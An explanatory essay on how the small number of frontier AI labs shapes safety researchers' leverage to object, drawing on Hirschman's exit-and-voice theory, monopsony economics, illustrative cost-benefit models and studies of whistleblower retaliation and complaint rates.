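# How concentration among frontier AI employers affects researchers' leverage to raise safety concerns

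## Exit, voice and employer power: the basic ideas

Only a few companies, known as frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of the people best placed to notice danger in these models work for the labs, including safety researchers, who work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. A lab gives its safety researchers the access they need to see these dangers, but it also pays their salaries and decides who can see which information.

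Suppose one of these researchers learns that the lab plans to release a model before the team has finished testing it for dangerous capabilities. The researcher can say nothing, object inside the company, go public, or leave. Someone might also do several of these in turn, such as objecting for a month, then quitting, then talking to a journalist. The researcher might be wrong, since a manager may know of other tests that cover the same danger. But even a correct objection may have no effect. The researcher has leverage only if ignoring the objection would hurt the lab enough to make it change its decision.

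Some people argue that the small number of frontier AI labs reduces researchers' leverage to raise safety concerns, because a researcher who falls out with one lab has few others to turn to, and the lab knows this. The counterargument is that these researchers are among the most sought-after workers in the world, so a lab should find it hard to ignore someone whom every rival wants to hire. Both arguments draw on older ideas about what happens when people can or can't leave.

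### Hirschman on leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways that firms, organisations and states learn they are getting worse. Unhappy people may leave, which he called exit: customers stop buying, members resign, employees quit. Or they may speak up to try to change the organisation's conduct, which he called voice. A manager who sees people leaving learns that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. People who speak up can explain the problem, but doing so takes effort, and the manager can listen and still do nothing.

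Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment that stops people from leaving at the first disappointment. Hirschman did not mean obedience. Loyal members may complain more than others because they would rather fix the organisation than leave it, and delaying their exit gives the complaint time to work.

Hirschman made two opposing claims about how exit affects voice. One is that a credible threat to leave makes voice stronger, because managers pay attention to complaints from people who could leave and whose departure would hurt. The threat is less credible if a researcher would lose most of their savings and their access to the field's best models by quitting, since they probably won't quit and their manager can work that out.

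The opposing claim is that easy exit removes the people who would have spoken up. Hirschman's best-known example was the Nigerian railway, which went on giving poor service even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers with the most to complain about switched to lorries instead of pressing the railway to improve, and because the railway could count on public money, the lost revenue did not force it to reform. Hirschman saw the same danger in state schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones. The same could happen at a lab if ten researchers who might have objected together leave one at a time for good jobs elsewhere, and the remaining safety team objects less.

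So under Hirschman's theory, a shortage of employers can either weaken or strengthen voice. It makes a threat to quit less believable, but it also keeps critics at the lab. The net effect depends on how badly the lab would miss the person, how quickly it could find a replacement, and whether the people who stay speak up.

There is a further difficulty in carrying the theory over to employees. In a later essay looking back on the book, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had taken exit to be generally costless, except where loyalty holds people back, and voice to be costly in time, effort and perhaps money. That is a fair description of a shopper changing brands. For an employee it can be the wrong way round. An objection in a meeting may take ten minutes, while resignation may mean giving up several years' worth of shares. (The objection may turn out to be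 expensive as well, if the company answers it with retaliation: dismissal, demotion or some other harm to a worker for raising a concern.)

Hirschman also noticed that people can still be affected by an organisation after they exit it. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. People in that position often stay on in the hope of preventing something worse. Hirschman pointed out that this reasoning can trap them, because the case for staying seems stronger as the organisation gets worse. A researcher who thinks a lab may build something dangerous to everyone is in a similar position, because changing jobs does not remove the researcher's own exposure to the danger.

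### Monopsony power

An employer has monopsony power when it can offer worse terms without losing most of its workers. Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, quote Milton Friedman's view that what protects an employee from coercion is "the existence of other employers". In the textbook competitive market this protection is complete, because a firm that cuts wages by 10% eventually loses its whole workforce to competitors. In practice, Naidu and Dube put the share of workers likely to leave after such a cut at perhaps 20 to 30%, even in large cities in rich countries.

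The word "monopsony" comes from Joan Robinson's *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) and literally means a single buyer, as monopoly means a single seller. Economists now use it more broadly. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) define monopsony power by how strongly a firm's workforce responds to the wage the firm pays. They leave out the number of employers because a firm may have power over its workers even when there are many other employers, and a very large employer may have little if its workers regard other jobs as close substitutes. Counting frontier labs is therefore a start, but it does not show how much power any of them has.

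Economists usually name three sources of the power: few employers, the cost of searching for jobs, and differences between jobs.

People tend to think of employer power as coming from a small number of employers, with the company town as the extreme case. Labour-market concentration is the degree to which a few employers account for most of the jobs of a given kind. In the standard model, each firm chooses how many people to hire while taking its rivals' hiring as given. The responsiveness of labour supply to one firm's pay then equals the responsiveness for the whole market divided by that firm's share of the jobs. If the market figure is 1, a 1% rise in pay everywhere draws in 1% more workers. Each of five equal-sized labs would then face a figure of 5, while each of two would face a figure of 2 and so would lose far fewer people by cutting pay.

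That result depends on how the firms compete. In *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, Azar and Marinescu (2024) also describe a model in which firms compete by setting wages for identical jobs. If workers earn less than they bring in, a rival has a reason to offer slightly more and hire the whole workforce, so two firms are enough to push pay up to the competitive level. Azar and Marinescu note that economists generally consider this model unrealistic for labour markets. But the claim that a bidding war protects researchers relies on the same logic, and the model shows that workers can have bargaining power even when there are few employers.

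Searching for a job also takes time and effort, and nobody sees every vacancy. Naidu and Dube point out that people hear about many openings only through their social networks. Caldwell and colleagues model this with a "consideration set", the few jobs a worker knows about and considers. Each employer added to the set tends to make the worker more willing to move. Contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor remove employers from the set.

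Jobs also differ in ways besides pay, such as the commute, the colleagues, the tasks and the sense of purpose. If a job suits someone better than their next best option, the employer can pay them less and still keep them. Caldwell and colleagues think this is probably the most important source of monopsony power in general. It could matter at a frontier lab too. A researcher who wants to study the most capable models, and who believes that one lab is more careful than the rest, may see no close substitute for that lab even if many other employers try to recruit them.

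### The markdown formula

The basic model turns this into a formula for pay. A worker's marginal revenue product is the extra revenue the firm earns by employing one more person like them. The elasticity of labour supply to the firm, ε, is the percentage change in its workforce for each 1% change in its wage, with other firms' wages held constant. If ε is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses 20% of its workers.

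Now suppose the firm pays everyone in the same kind of job the same wage. To hire one more person it has to raise the wage slightly, and it must then pay the rise to everyone already there. The true cost of the extra hire is therefore more than one wage. It comes to the wage × (1 + 1/ε). The firm keeps hiring until that cost equals the marginal revenue product, and rearranging gives:

wage = marginal revenue product × ε/(1 + ε)

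With ε = 4 the fraction is 4/5, so someone whose work adds $1 million a year would earn $800,000. The missing $200,000 is 20% of the worker's product, or 25% of the wage, and economists use both figures, which can cause confusion. Azar and Marinescu prefer the one based on the wage, because it measures how much pay would rise if the employer's power vanished. With ε = 1 the worker gets half. As ε grows without limit, the wage approaches the full product, which is the competitive case. Caldwell and colleagues report that most estimates of ε fall between 1 and 4, with a median of around 2.

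High pay does not rule out monopsony power, because the formula compares pay with what the work is worth to the firm. Azar and Marinescu observe that wages may rise as a market becomes more concentrated if the dominant firm has become much more productive. An employer may also have monopsony power without using it. Caldwell and colleagues give the example of a minimum wage that forces a firm to pay workers the full value of their work. The firm could still cut pay without losing all its workers if the law allowed it.

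The formula fits frontier researchers only loosely, because it applies to a firm that posts one wage for everyone. Caldwell and colleagues explain that when a worker bargains individually, pay can settle anywhere between the value of what the worker produces and their outside option, the best alternative they would have if they left or lost the job. For a researcher who negotiates a personal package, that alternative matters more directly than any market average.

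Economists built this theory to explain wages, but monopsony power also affects other terms of a job, and a hearing for safety concerns is arguably one of them. Naidu and Dube, with Adam Reich, surveyed Walmart employees and found that they valued fair treatment and predictable schedules, and valued them more when wages were higher. Their model implies that an employer with monopsony power will provide too little of anything workers value more at higher wages. Caldwell and colleagues add a point close to Hirschman's, that a firm offering everyone the same conditions will suit them to the worker who is on the edge of leaving and give less weight to the average worker's wishes. A lab therefore has more reason to please the researchers who care most about safety if they are also the most likely to leave than if they would stay whatever happened. Nobody in this literature measured tolerance of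 dissent at AI companies, so these findings apply to safety objections only by analogy.

### Shares and contracts

A lab can also make it harder for researchers to leave or speak up through how it pays them and the agreements it asks them to sign. AI companies, like other technology companies, pay staff partly in shares, which usually become the employee's own gradually, on a schedule called *vesting*. A *vesting cliff* is an initial period of employment, often a year, during which no shares vest. With a four-year grant of 4,800 shares and a one-year cliff, a researcher who quits after eleven months gets no shares, while one who stays a full year gets 1,200 at once and then typically 100 more each month.

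A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees may have to wait for a *tender offer*, an organised sale in which they can turn some of their shares into cash. If the company lists on the stock market, a *lock-up* usually bars insiders from selling for some months. Either arrangement can leave a researcher with valuable shares but too little cash to hire a lawyer or go a year without work.

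Other terms restrict speech. A *non-disclosure agreement* bars the signer from revealing specified information, such as test results or product plans. Someone who has signed only this agreement may call the lab reckless in public, but may not release the internal document that shows it. A *non-disparagement agreement* bars the signer from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and based on facts already in the newspapers.

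A *clawback* is a company's cancellation or recovery of pay or shares that an employee has already earned. It differs from the ordinary forfeiture of unvested shares on resignation, because the employee has not yet earned those shares. If a company can use a clawback against former staff who criticise it, leaving no longer frees them to speak.

### Why the public depends on insiders

Silence inside a lab matters to outsiders because they can see so little of what happens there. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request, says that most of what is known about developers' practices comes from what the developers chose or were required to publish. Employees disclose information only in exceptional circumstances. The report mentions a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of frontier companies and other AI researchers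 asked for a "right to warn" about advanced AI.

The case for relying on insiders predates current AI models. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a repost of a 2019 law-review article, argues for it by comparing AI with corporate wrongdoing, where whistleblowers have been especially effective because the company knows much more than anyone checking on it. AI has the same imbalance because its systems are hard to interpret even with full access, and trade secrecy and copyright can deny outsiders that access.

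Once a model is on sale, outsiders can probe it for dangerous knowledge or try to get round its safeguards. But they can't test a model that the lab is still using only internally, and they have no way of knowing that a manager cut an evaluation short or overruled the person who ran it. Rules that require labs to publish safety reports reduce this problem, but the lab still writes the report, and the people most likely to notice a false one are its employees.

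## How a researcher's fallback job affects the decision to speak

A researcher who is thinking of objecting to a release has to weigh the good it might do against what it might cost. A simple inequality shows where a fallback job comes into this. It is only an illustration, and the figures that follow are invented. The researcher speaks if

p × B > q × (V − O) + c × C

B is what changing the lab's decision is worth to the researcher, expressed as the largest sum they would give up to see it changed. p is the chance that speaking up changes it. Against that gain stand two possible losses. With chance q the researcher loses the job. The job is worth V, but the researcher would still have their outside option, O, so they lose only the difference. And with chance c the company cancels shares that have already vested, whose value is C. (Unvested shares count as part of V, because they go when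 the job goes.)

### A worked example

Suppose staying is worth $4 million to a researcher over the next few years, and they see a 30% chance of losing the job if they object. If a rival lab would hire them on terms worth $3.5 million, the expected loss from objecting is 0.3 × $0.5 million, or $150,000. If their best alternative is a job outside the frontier labs worth $1 million, the expected loss is 0.3 × $3 million, or $900,000, which is six times as much.

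If speaking also carries a 50% chance of losing $2 million of vested shares, the expected loss rises by $1 million in both cases, and the researcher with the good fallback loses most of their relative advantage. A rival's offer makes up for the lost salary, but it makes up for the lost shares only if the rival agrees to replace them too.

If changing the decision is worth $3 million to the researcher, the inequality also gives the lowest chance of success at which speaking makes sense:

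| Best alternative | Threat to vested shares | Expected loss | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 million | None | $0.15 million | 5% |
| $1 million | None | $0.9 million | 30% |
| $3.5 million | 50% chance of losing $2 million | $1.15 million | 38% |
| $1 million | 50% chance of losing $2 million | $1.9 million | 63% |

*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) uses much the same comparison for harassment complaints. In its model, a worker reports harassment if the expected gain exceeds the chance of a retaliatory firing times the loss from being fired. The worker's fallback is an average of a new job and unemployment benefit, weighted by the chance of finding work. The same method would give the researcher's $3.5 million fallback if they had an 80% chance of a new job worth $4 million and a 20% chance of one worth $1.5 million. A hiring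 freeze at rival labs would therefore make speaking riskier even if those labs paid their recruits as much as before.

In Dahl and Knepper's model, each worker reports harassment only above a certain level of severity, and a worse fallback raises that level. Firms then let more harassment happen, because preventing it costs money and fewer people complain. At a lab, the equivalent would be that researchers object only to the gravest risks and managers become careless about the rest.

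The comparison is imperfect because a harassed worker who wins gets compensation and an end to the harassment, whereas most of the benefit of a safer model goes to strangers. B therefore depends on how much the researcher cares about other people, and each member of a team can hope that someone else will object.

### When the lab gives way

The lab has its own sum to do. It gives way if

chance that a refusal makes the researcher leave × cost of losing them > cost of the concession

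If refusing a researcher's safety request creates a 40% chance that the researcher leaves, and losing them would cost the lab $5 million in recruitment and delay, the lab expects to lose $2 million by refusing. It would agree to an extra week of testing that costs $1 million, but not to a month's delay that costs $20 million.

This sum largely determines p, so a good fallback helps the researcher in two ways. It reduces what they lose by speaking, and it makes them more likely to leave if the lab refuses, which gives the lab more reason to agree. But the risk of a departure gives the lab a reason to agree only if agreeing would prevent it. Someone who has already resigned has less to lose by speaking, because they have no job left to lose, but the lab can no longer keep them by changing its mind.

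Concentration has two opposing effects on the lab's expected loss from a researcher leaving. With fewer labs to go to, the researcher is less likely to leave. But if they do, they are more likely to join a direct rival and take their knowledge of the lab's methods with them. If concentration cut the chance of departure from 40% to 10%, the cost of losing the researcher would have to rise from $5 million to more than $20 million for the threat to carry more weight than before. An increase that large is easy to imagine for someone who knows how to train the lab's next model. It is harder to imagine for someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, although a rival might want that person too.

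Losing a researcher may also cost a lab less over time. Axios's *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that some researchers fear they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* similarly argues that AI workers are irreplaceable for now but are working to make themselves obsolete. If AI tools cut the cost of losing the researcher to $1 million, a 40% chance of departure has an expected cost to the lab of only $400,000.

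A researcher can change a manager's mind without a threat, by convincing the manager that the concern is right. *A Simple Model of Voice* (Banerjee and Somanathan, 2001) treats speaking up as a way to pass information to a leader. In its model, little information reaches the leader of a large group with differing views when the leader cannot tell the members apart. A researcher whom the manager knows and trusts could therefore have influence, and a high p, without the leverage of an outside offer.

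### Formal models of exit and voice

Hirschman argued both that a credible threat to leave strengthens voice and that easy exit weakens it. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) shows how both can be true.

In his model, leaders and members divide a value of 1 between them by choosing a policy. If the members leave, each side gets a fixed payoff. The two payoffs add up to less than 1, so both sides can do better if the members stay. Leaders make unorganised members a take-it-or-leave-it offer that is just enough to keep them. Members who organise incur a cost but can bargain, and the two sides then split the gains from staying together equally.

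Suppose a lab and its researchers would each get 0.2 if the researchers left, and a walkout would destroy a further 0.6. Researchers who don't organise receive 0.2. If they organise, they also get half of the 0.6, for a total of 0.5, so organising is worthwhile if it costs them less than 0.3. If their fallback were 0.6 instead, a walkout would destroy only 0.2. They would get 0.6 without organising and 0.7 with it, so they would organise only if it cost less than 0.1. A better fallback therefore makes organised researchers more powerful but gives researchers less reason to organise.

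Researchers also gain less from organising if the lab can manage well without them. If their fallback is again 0.2 but the lab can get 0.6 without them, bargaining raises their share only from 0.2 to 0.3. Gehlbach's example is Russia in the 1990s, where workers often put up with long wage delays and did not strike. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear from workers leaving. He offers this only as a partial explanation, but employer dominance did coincide with workers' silence.

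Leaders in the model always gain by making it harder for members to organise, but not always by making it harder for them to leave. Members who can't leave settle for less, but they are also more likely to organise. East Germany encouraged some of its loudest opponents to emigrate while it suppressed dissent at home. A lab that wanted a quiet workforce might likewise make it easy for critics to leave.

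Gehlbach assumed that members are all alike, know each other's preferences, and organise whenever it would benefit them, which may not be true of real colleagues. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models whistleblowing in Britain's health service as succeeding only if enough colleagues support it, while those who don't may stand aside or actively undermine it. A researcher's p would then depend on guesses about what the rest of the team will do. Ten people might all keep quiet about the same flaw because each doubts that the other nine would back them.

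In Clark, Golder and Golder's (2017) *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, a government that has taken something from a citizen gives it back only if the citizen would rather leave than put up with the loss, and the government values keeping the citizen more than what it took. Applied to AI labs, this means that a researcher needs a good exit option to have leverage, but that option isn't enough if the lab doesn't mind losing the researcher.

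In an extended version of the game, the government foresees this and never takes anything from citizens who meet both conditions, so they have no need to complain. This makes silence hard to interpret, since quiet researchers may be satisfied, may have given up, or may work for managers who already avoid decisions that would make the researchers leave.

Clark and colleagues also found that people who cannot leave may still win concessions if the government cannot tell who is able to leave. A researcher with no outside offer might benefit in the same way, at least until the lab learns that they have none.

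Most of this theory is hard to test because disputes between employers and staff usually stay private. Cumming (2026), in *Owning What Can Quit*, found an exception in academic journals, where a publisher often owns the title but the editors can resign and start a competitor. In his model, the owner gives way if it would lose more from the editors leaving than it gains from the disputed policy. He coded 57 mass resignations from 2015 to 2026. In 19 of them the owner had replaced or removed an editor, and no owner reversed such a decision after the board resigned. Owners gave way after three of the other 38, and all three disputes were over individual papers, where the owners had less to gain by holding firm. The difference between the two groups is not statistically significant.

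A list of resignations also leaves out threats that worked. In 2018, the publisher Wiley planned to appoint new editors of the *European Law Journal* without consulting the journal's board, but it dropped the plan after the board protested and before anyone resigned. Cumming concludes that speaking up works before people resign, not after.

He applies the same reasoning to OpenAI in November 2023, when the board removed the chief executive. Microsoft said it could hire the entire staff, and about 600 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there. Within days the chief executive returned and the company had a new board. The threat was credible because one large company could absorb the whole staff, so a market with few employers can still offer a strong fallback. But most of the company was demanding the chief executive's return, and a lone safety researcher who wants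 to delay a product doesn't have that collective support.

### Similar rivals, locked-in staff and pay rises

The inequality treats a rival's offer as a substitute for the present job, but it may be a poor substitute for a researcher whose complaint is about safety. If every lab would have released the model after the same tests, moving protects the researcher's income but doesn't reduce the danger. The researcher then has less reason to carry out a threat to leave over safety, and the lab can work that out. One noticeably more careful rival could give the researcher more leverage than several that behave like the present employer.

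The inequality also leaves out the option of quitting silently, which is open to anyone with a good alternative. A poor fallback removes that option and so, as in Hirschman's theory, may push some people towards speaking. A researcher who can't easily leave might also join colleagues in a protest, or stop trying. *Disaffection at Work* (2026), which studied workers in Italy and France, measured support for collective voice and disengagement as well as intentions to quit.

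The risk of speaking depends heavily on how easily the lab can dismiss the researcher. With a fallback of $1 million and a 30% chance of dismissal, the researcher in the earlier example expects to lose $900,000 by speaking. If secure employment cut that chance to 2%, the expected loss would be $60,000, less than the well-connected researcher faces without job security. Researchers with a middling fallback may be in the worst position, because it is too weak to worry the lab but good enough that they would sooner leave than organise.

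Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed AI activists' successes partly to the scarcity of their skills, and took their high salaries as a sign of bargaining power. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and said there weren't enough of them to go round. Belfield's main example from inside a company is Google's 2018 decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, after 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. He also notes that protests over technology companies' work with US immigration agencies had less clear results.

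A high salary shows only that an employer will pay to keep someone. A lab that expects to lose $2 million if a researcher leaves would give them a $1 million rise to stay, but it would still refuse a delay that costs $20 million. The researcher's outside offer is therefore enough to get them a rise but not a delay on safety grounds.

A raise may be the lab's cheapest response to a safety objection, if it persuades the researcher to stay. It also gives the researcher more to lose by speaking up again. If the raise increases the value of the job from $4 million to $5 million while the rival's offer stays at $3.5 million, the expected loss from speaking triples, from $150,000 to $450,000.

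### What would count against the theory

If fallback jobs matter, researchers with good outside offers should object to smaller risks than equally worried colleagues without them. If both groups objected equally often and to equally small risks, that would suggest that something else determines who speaks, such as personal conviction or trust in the manager.

Threats to vested shares are likely to silence even researchers whom every rival wants to hire. They are likely to matter most for people who have already left, since they have no job to lose. If a company withdrew such a threat and its former staff said no more than before, fear of losing their shares probably had not kept them quiet.

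If the model of the employer is right, a lab should make concessions before researchers leave, and most of those concessions should require it to give up little. Repeated cases in which a lab abandoned a profitable release after one researcher resigned would contradict the model. It would also be contradicted if a lab made major concessions as readily to staff with no outside offers as to staff with several, unless the staff had persuaded the lab that they were right.

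Testing how concentration affects researchers' leverage requires a comparison over time or between specialisms. If a group of researchers came to have fewer possible employers, and their lab then accepted more of their objections, what the lab feared losing to direct rivals may have outweighed the researchers' weaker fallback. Counting public complaints would not be enough, because researchers may stay silent whether or not they have leverage. The evidence would have to include what researchers asked for in private and how the lab responded.

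## What studies of other workplaces show

Economists have studied parts of this argument among other workers. Some compared wages in places with few and many employers. Others looked at whether people complain less when losing a job would hurt them more, or traced the careers of people who had reported their employers. Most of the workers in these studies earn far less than AI researchers, and they mostly complained about illegal conduct. Both differences limit how far the results apply to frontier labs.

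### Do fewer employers mean worse terms?

A common measure of labour-market concentration is the Herfindahl index, H, which adds up the squares of the employers' shares of the jobs. Five equal employers give an H of 0.2, two give 0.5, and a single employer gives 1. Squaring the shares gives more weight to large employers. If one of five labs had half the jobs, another had a fifth and the other three had a tenth each, H would be 0.32 instead of 0.2.

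Naidu and Posner (2021), in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, show how the standard model connects this index to pay:

(marginal revenue product − wage) ÷ wage = H ÷ η

Here η measures how strongly labour supply across the whole market responds to wages. If η is 1, workers produce 20% more than they earn with five equal employers, 32% more in the lopsided market and 50% more with two equal employers. If η is 0.5, each of these gaps doubles.

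Naidu and Posner cite studies by Benmelech and colleagues, Azar and colleagues, and Rinz that found lower wages where local concentration was higher. They warn that the interpretation may depend heavily on how the economist defines the market. If the market for AI researchers includes only frontier labs, H is high. But many researchers could move to other technology companies if every lab cut pay, so η would also be high and the predicted gap could be small.

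Comparisons between places have another weakness. A town that has lost two of its three factories has fewer employers, but it also has less work, and wages might have fallen for that reason alone.

Mergers offer a better test, because the number of employers drops on a known date. When two hospitals in the same town merge, a nurse who dislikes one can no longer take a job at the other, while a hospital cleaner can still go to a school or an office. If concentration lowers pay, nurses' wages should fall behind those of nurses in towns without a merger, and cleaners' wages should change much less. A safety researcher whose skills are worth most at a frontier lab is in the same position as the nurse. Naidu and Dube see recent merger studies as evidence that employers have power over wages, but they consider measurements of how workers respond to pay more direct.

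Bassier, Dube and Naidu used Oregon records to compare similar workers who left the same firm for new employers that paid different wages. Workers whose new employers paid about 10% more were 20 to 30% less likely to quit later. Dube, Naidu and Reich measured how Walmart employees would respond to an outside offer. The chance that they would quit rose from about 8% for an offer of roughly $11 an hour to about 24% for roughly $15, so most would have turned down even the higher offer.

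These results fit Naidu and Posner's main argument, that much monopsony power would survive even if no market were concentrated.

Employer power can fall even when the number of employers stays the same. Autor, Dube and McGrew found that when US employers were short of staff after the pandemic, workers, particularly those without a college degree, became more likely to leave low-paying firms for better-paying ones. Strong demand for AI researchers could similarly weaken labs' power over them, even if there are few labs.

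Scarce skills do not always prevent employers from gaining power, though. Naidu and Dube mention a $1.6 billion lawsuit in which 1,200 fighters accused the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts company, of unfair competition in the labour market. This is only an accusation, but the fighters have rare skills and few places to sell them.

### The Silicon Valley no-poaching agreements

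In the 2000s, several Silicon Valley firms, including Apple and Google, secretly agreed not to recruit one another's employees. This case is the closest precedent for frontier AI because it involved skilled technology workers whom large companies badly wanted to hire.

Naidu and Posner describe a model in which workers keep looking for better jobs while employed and firms try to poach them. Pay depends on how often offers arrive compared with how often jobs end. When offers are very frequent, competition pushes pay up to the full value of the work, and when they almost never come, workers earn no more than the lowest wage they would accept. A no-poaching agreement makes offers less frequent, so it can lower pay even though every employer is still hiring.

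The agreement raises what Naidu and Posner call "effective concentration", measured here by the Herfindahl index (H). Suppose five equal labs stopped competing for one another's staff and hired as if they were one company. H would in effect rise from 0.2 to 1. With η at 1, researchers' pay would fall from 83% of what they produce to 50%. A real agreement would probably have a smaller effect, because employees can still apply to a rival that has promised not to approach them.

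Naidu and Posner observe that firms seldom try to poach each other's workers outside extremely high-skill industries. An agreement not to poach therefore has little effect on most workers but a large effect on engineers who were used to getting calls from recruiters. Engineers also learn from those calls what other employers would pay them. A researcher who gets no calls may think their outside options are worse than they are, and so keep quiet about safety concerns.

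The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about AI researchers. Firms have little reason to make such an agreement unless they are competing hard for the same people, which suggests that a few employers can be enough to start a bidding war. But a few employers can also reach a secret agreement more easily than a hundred can, and rival offers give researchers leverage only as long as the labs keep competing.

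The agreements concerned recruitment, so they are at most evidence about how good engineers' other job options were. They don't show whether engineers at these firms became less willing to object to their employers' decisions.

### Do people complain less when their fallback is worse?

Unemployment benefits are part of what workers can fall back on if they lose their jobs, and governments sometimes change these benefits by large amounts. Economists can use the changes to study how the financial cost of losing a job affects workers' complaints.

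Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits. After an increase, employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the added complaints had substance. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, which Heese and Pérez-Cavazos judged by weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This pattern is good evidence that higher benefits encourage complaints by making retaliation less damaging to workers. An unrelated cause, such as workers having more time to fill in forms, would not obviously raise complaints mainly in those firms.

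Dahl and Knepper tested the same idea on sexual harassment, which often goes unreported. They estimate that at least 1 in 28 US workers is harassed at work each year, while only 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces anti-discrimination law. About 64% of the charges filed between 2000 and 2015 also alleged retaliation.

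Complaints that workers never file leave no record, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the quality of the complaints that were filed. Their model predicts that workers with less to fall back on will report only the more serious cases, which should raise the share of charges that the EEOC counts as having merit. The agency counts a charge this way if the employer settles, if the worker withdraws it after receiving benefits, or if investigators find reasonable cause to believe it.

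They first compared charges across states, industries and months. Each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the share of charges with merit, which was about 27%, by a relative 0.5 to 0.7%. Even the rise in US unemployment from 4.5% to 10% during the Great Recession would have moved the share by only about one percentage point.

North Carolina made a much larger change in July 2013, when it cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. The most a person could collect fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. The share of harassment charges with merit then rose from 21% by 7 percentage points relative to other Southern states that had not changed their benefits. North Carolina and those states had followed similar trends before the cut, and the difference lasted for at least three years. The state cut benefits because its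 unemployment fund was close to insolvency, so it is less likely that a change in the local job market caused both the cut and the rise.

Dahl and Knepper used this to estimate roughly how many complaints went unfiled. Workers in North Carolina filed 778 harassment charges after the reform. For the share with merit to return to its old level, they would have had to file at least 307 more, all without merit. By this estimate, the cut prevented more than a quarter of potential complaints.

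But the number of charges in North Carolina did not noticeably fall. Dahl and Knepper argue that firms allowed more harassment, as their model predicts, and that the new cases roughly replaced the milder ones people no longer reported. Alternatively, harassment could have worsened for some other reason while workers remained as willing to report it as before. Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" give some support to Dahl and Knepper's explanation, because they rose by 150% as unemployment peaked in the Great Recession, while formal charges barely changed. However, those figures are national, and the people searching may have been managers or students rather than workers who had been harassed.

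The *American Economic Review* published the final version of the study in March 2026. In its online appendix, *Why is Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper extended the data to about 195,000 charges filed from 1995 to 2016. When they compared counties instead of states and industries, they found a smaller effect: each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the share of charges with merit by 0.29%, or about seven charges in every 10,000. When they compared states and industries and also controlled for layoffs, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The evidence from unemployment is therefore weak, and the case for an effect rests more on the cuts to benefits.

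In the theory, someone whose employer has already fired them for complaining internally has no reason to worry about the job market when deciding whether to go to the EEOC. According to the appendix, each additional point of unemployment raised the share of charges with reasonable cause by about 1% among people who reported neither dismissal nor retaliation, and by about 0.5% among people who reported one or the other. The theory predicts this pattern, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

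Unemployment had almost no effect on the quality of discrimination charges that did not involve harassment, which fits the theory less well. If worse job prospects made people more reluctant to complain about anything, those charges should show the effect too. Perhaps more of them come from people who have already lost their jobs, but fear of job loss may also silence some kinds of complaint much more than others.

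Other studies examine changes in the risk of retaliation rather than in workers' fallback if they lose their jobs. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) studied US states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. They calculate that the spread of these rules explains 14% of the fall in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994. Dahl and Knepper also cite work by Grittner and Johnson, who found that when a federal programme stepped up immigration enforcement, Hispanic workers became less willing to complain about poor working conditions and injuries increased.

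Together, these studies are good evidence that people complain less when they have more to lose by speaking up. The size of the effect is much less certain, and it seems to depend on how likely the employer is to retaliate.

### What happened to people who sued

The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of whatever the government recovers, usually between 15 and 30%. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies how whistleblowing affects whistleblowers' careers, starting with more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, most of them about healthcare or defence.

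Court documents were available for 897 employees who had raised the problem internally before suing. According to these employees, their employers ignored the complaint in 60% of cases, tried to cover up the problem in 10%, and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. Employers fired 37% of them, harassed 16%, threatened 10% and demoted 6%. About a fifth reported no retaliation.

These figures probably make companies look worse than they usually are. When a company listens to an employee and fixes the problem, there is no lawsuit and so no court document. The employees were also describing companies they were in a legal dispute with. The figures do show that people who end up in court have often lost their jobs.

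Dey and colleagues then found profiles of 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, these people spent 1.1 years between leaving the accused company and starting their next job.

| Compared with the job at the accused company | Next job | Latest job, about 8 years after suing |
|---|---|---|
| Better or equivalent | 52% | 58% |
| Worse | 10% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 21% | 16% |
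| Not enough information | 16% | 15% |

Most of them recovered, though often after a difficult year. Earlier research found worse outcomes. Dyck and colleagues looked at 17 employees who exposed corporate fraud and found that 82% had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. The newer sample is larger, but it may overstate how many recover, since people whose careers have collapsed have less reason to keep an online profile.

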